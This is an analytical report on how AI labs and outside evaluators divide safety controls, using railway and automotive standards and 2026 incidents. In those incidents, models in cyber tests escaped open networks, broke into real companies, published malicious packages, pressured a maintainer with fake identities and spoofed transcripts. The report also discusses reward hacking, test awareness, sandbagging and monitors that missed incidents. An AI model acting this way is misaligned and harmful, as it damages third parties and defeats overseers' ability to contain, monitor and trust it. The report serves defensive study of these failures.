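Sometimes neither side runs a control because neither has thought of it. For example, the evaluator's engineers may have designed their network when the models they tested had no search tools. The lab's engineers may have since turned on search for every internal account, for reasons unrelated to testing. Each team has done its own job properly, but neither had a document stating that the network was designed for models without search.

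In other cases, both sides know about a control, but each thinks the other is running it. Suppose a hacking test runs overnight. The evaluator assumes the lab is monitoring it because the model runs on the lab's servers. The lab assumes the evaluator is monitoring it because it is the evaluator's test. If a manager asks whether anyone is monitoring the run, both teams will sincerely say yes. The manager would learn more by asking each team to name the person on duty overnight.

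The two failures need different remedies. To find a condition that nobody has thought of, people from both organisations have to go through what could go wrong and ask what would prevent it, because even a detailed list of responsibilities covers only the conditions already on it. When both sides already know the condition, they need to write down one name as responsible for it, because a thorough analysis of hazards can still leave everyone believing that the task is someone else's.

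### Conditions in railway signalling

Railway engineers have a formal procedure for this. A company that sells signalling equipment to many railways can't control how each one installs and maintains it. The company might assume in its safety calculations, for instance, that a technician tests a backup circuit once a year. The European standard EN 50129, whose Dutch edition is NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), calls such an assumption a safety-related application condition. The supplier of a general-purpose product must turn its assumptions about where and how customers will use the product into such conditions, unless it can show that the customers' own processes already cover them.

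The supplier must link every condition to at least one hazard, meaning a state of affairs that could lead to an accident. If nobody can find a hazard that would follow from ignoring the condition, either it isn't a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. Each condition also needs an identified receiver, such as the maintainer or the engineer who configures the equipment. The receiver must be able to understand the condition without opening another document, and an auditor must be able to check it.

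The customer then has to account for every condition in its own safety case, the document in which it argues that the whole system is safe. It must either provide evidence that it has met a condition or pass the condition on, in whole or in part, to the next user. A company that builds a complete signalling system can't test the backup circuit every year after handing the system over, so it passes that condition on to the railway's maintenance department.

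NEN includes a sample form with seven fields: an identifier, a short title, the activity or document the condition came from, the related hazard, the receiver, the text of the condition, and examples of how to verify it. An engineer who finds an unexplained maintenance rule years later can use the identifier and origin to trace it to the analysis behind it. The standard recommends tracing and verifying these conditions like any other safety requirement.

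It also warns against writing too many conditions. Each one makes work for the customer, and suppliers sometimes list conditions that better design would have avoided or that nobody could reasonably apply. Another problem it lists is a condition that people wrongly believe someone has applied. An AI evaluator might be tempted to protect itself with sixty conditions, most of them disclaimers. If the evaluator can block a connection itself, the lab should ask it to do so and remove the condition that the lab be careful.

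CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition, and countries have until May 31, 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The new edition keeps the sample form and a clause on managing these conditions.

### Assumptions in car parts

Carmakers have a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A chip company may develop a processor for brakes or steering before it knows which car will use it. The industry calls such a processor a safety element out of context. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier works from two sets of assumptions. Assumptions of use cover what the finished car will provide, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the car. Assumptions of environment include electrical characteristics and communication protocols.

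The supplier gives these to the carmaker in a safety manual, with instructions for integrating, configuring, testing and validating the part. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines the manual as a description of both the constraints and the activities that integration requires. The chipmaker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the company that builds the chip into a system to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

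Dividing the work between companies is still hard. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), an engineering paper on applying the idea in ordinary car development, lists distributing safety activities along the supply chain as one of the challenges of ISO 26262. The standard's part on supporting processes covers the interfaces between companies developing a system together. It also covers managing safety requirements, configurations and changes, according to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*.

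Both practices require more of the customer than a SOC report does. Wolf & Company advises readers of a SOC report to decide whether each complementary control applies to them, check that they operate it, record how, and plan to fix any gap. But a customer can file the report away without doing any of this, and the supplier may never know. If a railway supplier ignores a condition, its own safety case has a visible gap, and an independent assessor will read that safety case before the railway accepts the system.

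Change management would be just as useful to AI labs. If a lab replaces the model halfway through a series of tests, or the evaluator moves to another cloud company, someone should check which conditions still hold. A lab could keep the conditions in a spreadsheet with the seven railway fields plus the model version and the date of the last check.

These methods work only for conditions that someone has foreseen. Signalling engineers can draw on a long history of accidents, whereas people who test AI models for hacking ability have a few years of experience with models that keep changing. EN 50129 makes some allowance for surprises by requiring a plan to monitor the system in service and check that the assumptions behind the original safety assessment still hold.

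### An outsourced cyber evaluation

The table below uses an invented example. A lab has hired an evaluator to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The model runs on the lab's servers, and the evaluator rents test machines from a cloud company and uses them to connect to the model.

| Control | Who operates it | Evidence | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The evaluator blocks outgoing traffic from the test machines. The lab switches off web tools on its own servers. | A dated record of a failed attempt to reach an outside address before each run, and the lab's settings for the test account | The model can reach real computers. It may also look up answers, which would inflate its score. |
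| Scope instructions | The evaluator writes them. The lab approves them. | The exact text the model received, with the list of permitted targets | The model may attack any computer it can reach. |
| Model credentials | The lab issues access keys for named people and dates, and cancels them afterwards. The evaluator stores them and reports any loss. | The lab's list of active keys, and its usage log compared with the evaluator's schedule of runs | Someone outside the test can use an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off. |
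| Live monitoring | The evaluator watches network traffic. The lab watches the model's output. | A rota with names, and the response time to a harmless forbidden connection that the lab arranged as a trial | An escape continues until someone happens to read the logs. |
| Stop authority | The person on duty at either organisation can end the run without asking the other. | A timed drill, held at night or at a weekend | People who have noticed a problem wait for permission. |

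Most rows involve both organisations, and in these rows each side is most likely to leave a task to the other. Splitting them would be safer. For example, "Network isolation" could become one condition for the evaluator's firewall and another for the lab's web tools, each with a single receiver.

On the railway form, the condition for the web tools might have the identifier CY-02 and the title "Search off". Its origin would be the planning meeting for the test, and its hazard would be that the model reaches a real organisation's computers. The receiver would be the lab engineer who manages test accounts. The text could read "Before each run, switch off every tool on the test account that can fetch outside content." The engineer could verify this by telling the model to open a page on the lab's own web server and then checking the server's log for a visit. The model's statement that it has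 no internet access would not be enough, because models can be wrong about which tools they have.

The controls also partly compensate for one another's failures. If the firewall is open but the scope instructions are clear, the model may leave outside computers alone. But a lab shouldn't count on that, because instructions restrain a model only if it follows them, and an open connection led to the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems. Monitoring and the authority to stop the model depend on each other more closely. A person who sees the model attack a third party's server but can't stop it can only record the attack.

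The evaluator also needs to know how capable the model is, and the lab will usually know first. A railway safety case is valid only within a specified range of outside influences, such as temperature, and staying safe outside that range takes special measures. For a test network, the model's capability is one of those influences. The evaluator could state the most capable model for which it has tested the network's isolation, and the lab would then have to tell the evaluator before sending a more capable one.

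### A bought preference dataset

The next table is also invented. A lab buys 50,000 pairs of answers to train a model to respond safely to medical questions. In each pair, a label marks one answer as better. The supplier finds its labellers through a staffing platform.

| Control | Who operates it | Evidence | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling guidelines | The lab writes them and numbers each version. The supplier trains its labellers to use them. | The version number attached to each batch, and the labellers' results on practice items with known answers | Labellers consistently apply the wrong rule. They may agree with one another, so a check on agreement finds nothing. |
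| Access | The supplier decides who can read or change labels. The lab tells it when lab staff with accounts leave. | A list of accounts compared with current staff at both organisations, and a log of changes | Someone can copy or alter the labels, and nobody can tell which ones. |
| Provenance | The supplier records who wrote each answer and label, and gets the same records from the staffing platform. | A sample of items that the lab has traced back to a qualified person | Copied or machine-written work passes for expert judgement. |
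| Acceptance tests | The lab checks each batch before it trains on it. | Dated results, a pass mark that the lab set beforehand, and a list of rejected batches | Bad labels enter training, where they are much harder to find and remove. |

Checking the labelling guidelines is the clearest complementary control here. The supplier can promise that its labellers will follow the lab's instructions, but not that the instructions are right. Suppose the lab tells labellers to prefer the more cautious answer and forgets to add that refusing to discuss an overdose is dangerous when someone needs urgent help. Even if every labeller did excellent work, the dataset would still train the model to withhold that help. The lab should have a doctor read the guidelines before the supplier labels anything.

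A carve-out matters for data because it can leave provenance unchecked. The supplier may keep excellent records of its own staff while the staffing platform knows only that somebody with a particular login did the work. If the supplier's assurances exclude the platform's controls, the lab has to ask the platform how it checks identities and qualifications, or find another way to test the labellers' knowledge.

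With acceptance tests, each side may check less because it expects the other to check more. If each believes the other catches 90 per cent of bad batches, and so runs a quick check that catches only half, each expects 5 per cent of them to get through. If the two checks miss batches independently, 25 per cent actually do (0.50 × 0.50). The two sides could discover this by sharing the percentage of deliberately planted errors that their own checks caught.

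## How outsourced cyber tests reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, models from three AI labs took hacking tests on networks that the labs wrongly believed were closed. Nobody noticed the mistake, and the models broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, ran all of these tests. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular builds imitation company networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, typically within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check each set-up by hand.

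### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

On July 21, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By July 24, the company had found three incidents across six runs.

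All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had written in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the software that normally blocks hacking requests, as is usual when a lab wants to measure a model's full ability.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that also belonged to a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

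Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's database.

An internal research model could not reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

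The models only had to exploit basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords. They didn't have to break out of the test network because it already allowed connections to outside systems.

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI seems to have learned of this only because Anthropic had searched its own records. In OpenAI's case too, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI reports that its model exploited the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Meta separately disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

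In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a further set of runs with internet access. Its July search had covered every run on its list, but these runs were not on it. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the evaluator in that case as well.

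Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four known incidents are a small sample for testing a search method. A scan that missed 40 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4).

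### A condition neither side had checked

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and reports that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until July. In their posts, neither company explains what it had understood. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so it may have built an environment in which the connection could be on and expected its customers to write prompts that accounted for this. Or both companies may have wanted the connection closed and each thought the other had confirmed that it was.

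On the first reading, Irregular's test depended on a complementary control, a task Irregular expected Anthropic, its customer, to perform. Anthropic had to write a prompt that matched the network and told the model which systems to leave alone. On either reading, Anthropic's prompt depended on a control at Irregular, because the prompt's statement about internet access was true only if Irregular had closed the connection, and nobody had tested whether it had.

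The prompt did more harm than an ordinary missing control, which only fails to stop an error. A model told it has no internet access has a reason to treat every machine it can reach as part of the exercise. Irregular points out that the instructions for the test with the shared name included the target's internal addresses. But Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look, and giving a model its target's addresses doesn't tell it to avoid other machines.

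Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as testing every route to the internet and monitoring the runs live. Other checks follow from the details of each incident.

| Check | What the lab could have done | What Irregular could have done | What the check could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Ask for a dated record of failed attempts to reach an outside address, or make the attempts itself | Try to get out from every machine, using every credential the model could find | The open connection, before any model used it |
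| Scope | List the permitted targets in the prompt and forbid all others | Supply that list with each scenario | The disagreement about internet access, when the two sides compared notes |
| Target's name | Search the web for the name | Search again before each set of runs | The real website with the fictional company's name |
| Working target | Ask for proof that the exercise has a solution | Confirm that the simulated target responds | The dead ends that sent two of the models looking elsewhere |
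| Live monitoring | Raise an alarm when public addresses appear in the transcript | Raise an alarm when unexpected traffic leaves the network | A break-in while it was still in progress |

The name check would have helped least. Irregular normally runs this check and missed this website anyway. The other break-ins Anthropic described in July also did not depend on a shared name. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, because the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and didn't publish the package until about its 1,400th.

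### Reading transcripts or testing the connection

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1,000 of those runs at random. The chance of picking at least one of the six is

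1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.042

or about 4 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have needed a sample of about 55,000.

The reviewer would also have had to recognise the incident, which is hard in a hacking test because nearly every transcript is full of suspicious activity. Irregular found that the break-ins usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns. If the reviewer recognised half of the break-ins in the sampled transcripts, the overall chance of finding one would have been only about 2 per cent.

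Testing the connection directly would have been far more effective, because it was open whether or not a model used it. The machine in the Opus 4.7 test had direct internet access, so an engineer could have found the problem at once by trying to load a public web page from it. Even if the connection had been open in only one run in ten, testing it in 22 randomly chosen runs would have given a 90 per cent chance of finding it open.

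The engineer would have had to be more thorough in the Mythos 5 test. That model reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so a check from its starting machine might have found nothing wrong. The check proposed for Irregular in the table above therefore covers every machine and every credential. That takes longer than loading one page, but it's still much less work than reading 55,000 transcripts.

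### A test with deliberate internet access

UK AISI had a different problem the same month. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and had tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the labs' filters against hacking.

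On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the test runs within about an hour. The institute then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

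A connection test would not have caught the problem because the connection was supposed to be open. OpenAI reports that the institute's prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the open internet. An auditor would call this a flaw in the design of the control rather than in its operation.

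UK AISI was also relying on the labs' alignment training to keep its own test safe, and it had not examined that reliance closely enough. It explains that detailed instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with this training, which is meant to make a model behave well. It also admits that it did not reconsider the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

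Some of the exercises were also harder than UK AISI had intended. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led models to conclude that they could not solve the task without going out of bounds. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

Reading transcripts would have worked much better for UK AISI than for Anthropic, since about one in twelve of UK AISI's runs contained an unsanctioned action. A random sample of 20 runs would have included at least one of these about 85 per cent of the time. But reviewers would still have found the action only after it happened, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

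Models from different labs also affected one another. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and one agent posted messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. A lab that sends a model to an evaluator should therefore ask whether its model could find anything left by other labs' models. UK AISI did not tell OpenAI about the incident until August 3, six days after discovering it.

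### OpenAI's internal test

No outside evaluator ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) describes an isolated environment in which models could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Trying to load a public website from the environment beforehand would not have revealed the flaw.

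A lab that moves its cyber tests in-house can avoid misunderstandings with a supplier, but the models may still find a way out that its engineers don't know about. The failure in Irregular's environment was much more basic, since the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get out.

METR later spent six days investigating on site at OpenAI, without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the results. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Seven per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. This gives labs good reason to ask evaluators for network logs as well as transcripts, and to make sure the model under test can't alter either.

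### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic attributed the Irregular incidents more to the test setup than to the models' alignment. It relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. By August 31, it was describing a security failure and two alignment problems. In its fuller assessment of September 9, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence around them in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

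The company had meanwhile run experiments in which it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in the transcripts separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it kept acting outside the test network in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without the evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it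 looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when replays included clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model had stopped on its own, and in July Anthropic had counted this as a hopeful sign, but the model carried on in most replays.

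Each replay in these experiments began partway through a run, so the model may simply have been continuing what it had already started. Anthropic also relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Still, the experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations, which changed depending on how researchers phrased the question.

Others put more of the blame on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Irregular argues that the attack on the website with the shared name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is fair as a point about ability, but it doesn't explain why a model would continue after recognising that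 its target was real.

The open connection is enough for a lab to conclude that it cannot rely on the evaluator's containment. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Separately, the models' behaviour helps the lab judge how far it can count on instructions if that isolation fails.

The evidence that clear instructions keep a model within scope is mixed. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When researchers later inserted a reminder to stay within scope just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time. UK AISI's prompt had named some systems as off limits, but a few runs still went badly wrong. A lab should therefore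 insist on clear instructions but not accept them as a substitute for a closed network.

Newer models may be more cautious. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models also behaved better in later tests using UK AISI's scenario. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it came from awareness, it might disappear on real systems.

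### What the labs and evaluators changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. On August 31 it announced that it had resumed them, and that it had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in an isolated environment that by default can connect only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
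- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. Write the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

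These practices directly address what went wrong at Irregular. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a claim that there is no connection becomes false. Some tests will still need internet access, and for those Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope.

Anthropic's published list of practices does not require evaluators to send it a record of each check, so the evaluators' commitment alone gives Anthropic at most Type 1 evidence. Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests, where it also found misconfigured environments that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

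Monitoring also needs testing. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a separate set of monitors, which checks a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. An alarm triggered by any unexpected traffic leaving the network would not depend on the model's reasoning.

OpenAI said on August 4 that its review of outside testing would also cover how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. These decisions come before any network check, and UK AISI's incident shows why they need checking too.

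Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding its manual reviews, setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planning a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's set-up. It also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely but gave no publication date.

Security specialists who spoke to The Record found Irregular's account inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that it gave no dates or named owners for the corrective work, and no criteria outsiders could use to check it. He also objected that Irregular had offered three different explanations for the shared name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is designed. Checking names again before each run would solve only the last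 of these problems.

A more pressing question for Irregular's customers is whether the fault was in one evaluation scenario or in something the scenarios shared. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic found that its first three incidents each involved a different one. If only one scenario was faulty, a lab only needs to recheck that test. A shared fault would put every test Irregular ran on the same system in doubt until someone checks each test's connection.

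UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

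Government agencies have since published voluntary guidance along similar lines. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises American developers and evaluators to expect that models will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

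METR agreed to investigate the four Irregular incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report. For now, the public accounts of what went wrong between the labs and Irregular come mainly from the companies themselves.

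## When an outside test result can carry weight

Closing the test network keeps a model away from other people's computers, but the evaluator's score can still be wrong. If an evaluator reports that an unreleased model solved 3 of 20 hacking tasks, and the lab wants to tell the public that the model is a poor hacker, the lab first has to find out why the model failed the other 17. The model may have lacked the skill, but it may also have run out of time, refused to help, lacked a tool that any real attacker would have, or recognised the test and held back.

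Under every explanation except the first, the model looks safer than it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this a false negative, meaning that the model has a dangerous ability nobody detects. If the evaluator instead overestimates the ability, which is a false positive, the lab may delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily. After a false negative, it may release a dangerous model with too little protection. Labs also have a commercial reason to welcome low scores, so those scores need more scrutiny than high ones.

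### Testing the right model

Evaluators who test before a release usually get a version from partway through development. If the lab keeps training the model after the test, the released model may be more capable than the tested version, in which case the score will make it look safer than it is. If the evaluator tests a version without safeguards and readers assume that the public can use that version, the released model will look more dangerous than it is.

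An evaluator without early access can test only the released product. That product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits may keep the evaluator from running enough tests to get a statistically meaningful result.

The lab should compare the version, settings, tools and safeguards the evaluator recorded with those of the system it releases. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

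### Access and time

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internal activity and can fine-tune the model (train it further).

An evaluator with only black-box access is more likely to miss an ability that the model doesn't readily display. Too little time can lead an evaluator to underestimate a model, by not finding the best way to bring out an ability, or to overestimate it, by not discovering that an impressive success came from a faulty task. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days.

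Labs restrict access partly for security. The Google-supported study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the test should have ended, and assigns each countermeasure to the lab, the evaluator or both. A lab can also let evaluators use some white-box methods through a restricted interface, without handing over the model.

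The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe match the Code's terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
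| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The requirement in the last row is hard to meet. AL3 may be the right level if a lab intends to base a release decision on an outside test, but evaluators often have only black-box access.

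### Getting the model to show what it can do

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, and it depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. An evaluator with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

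A test result also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When UK AISI raised the limit in its network tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. In such a case, OpenAI wants evaluators to present the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

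OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks in once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker pays about $1,000 per break-in. A lab that published only the 5 per cent success rate would make the model look safer than it does at $1,000 per break-in.

Tests of safeguards have the same problem, since a weak attack makes a safeguard look strong. UK AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied, and built a harness that applied it throughout a long conversation. An evaluator who tried only single prompts might have missed how far the attack could go. But an evaluator with a far larger budget than any plausible attacker could overstate the danger.

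If a lab wants to claim that its new model is less dangerous than the last, the strongest harness may not be the right one, because the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both models. METR does this when it estimates the length of tasks that different models can complete, and it re-evaluated models after changing its tasks and software.

### Scoring the answers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. At first, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

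The original score made GPT-5.4 look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than METR's corrected estimate did. Contamination also inflates scores, because the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up during the test. Refusals and broken tasks usually lower the score. For example, a model can't repair a program if the evaluator forgot to include one of its files, so failing that task doesn't show that the model is bad at programming.

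Tests of good behaviour can err in the opposite direction, because a model that has learned to give the answers a grader likes will look safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether labs' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. She doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" claims about loss of control, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. A lab can therefore have more confidence in an outside count of successful hacks than in an outside verdict that its model is aligned.

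### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In the reverse experiment, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

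In the first experiment, an evaluator who saw only the unedited behaviour would have recorded just over half the covert actions that o3 took without those thoughts. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test only if it writes that suspicion down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, but its internal activity showed signs of unstated suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. The methods for reading internal activity are new and can make mistakes, so the second figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

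A related worry is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered nearly every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

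OpenAI and Apollo Research draw different practical conclusions from results like these. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the awareness alongside the score. It shares reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception or sandbagging, and explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Apollo thinks evaluators must assume that awareness affects every black-box result. For loss-of-control tests, it wants at least the raw reasoning, the right to fine-tune, versions with weaker safeguards and access to the model's internal activity.

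Apollo also asks for parity, meaning that if a lab's own staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too, unless the lab can show that they don't need to. This is a sensible requirement because a lab that already uses a method can hardly call it impractical. But parity would achieve little at a lab whose own staff never look inside the model, so there is good reason to set a minimum level of access as well.

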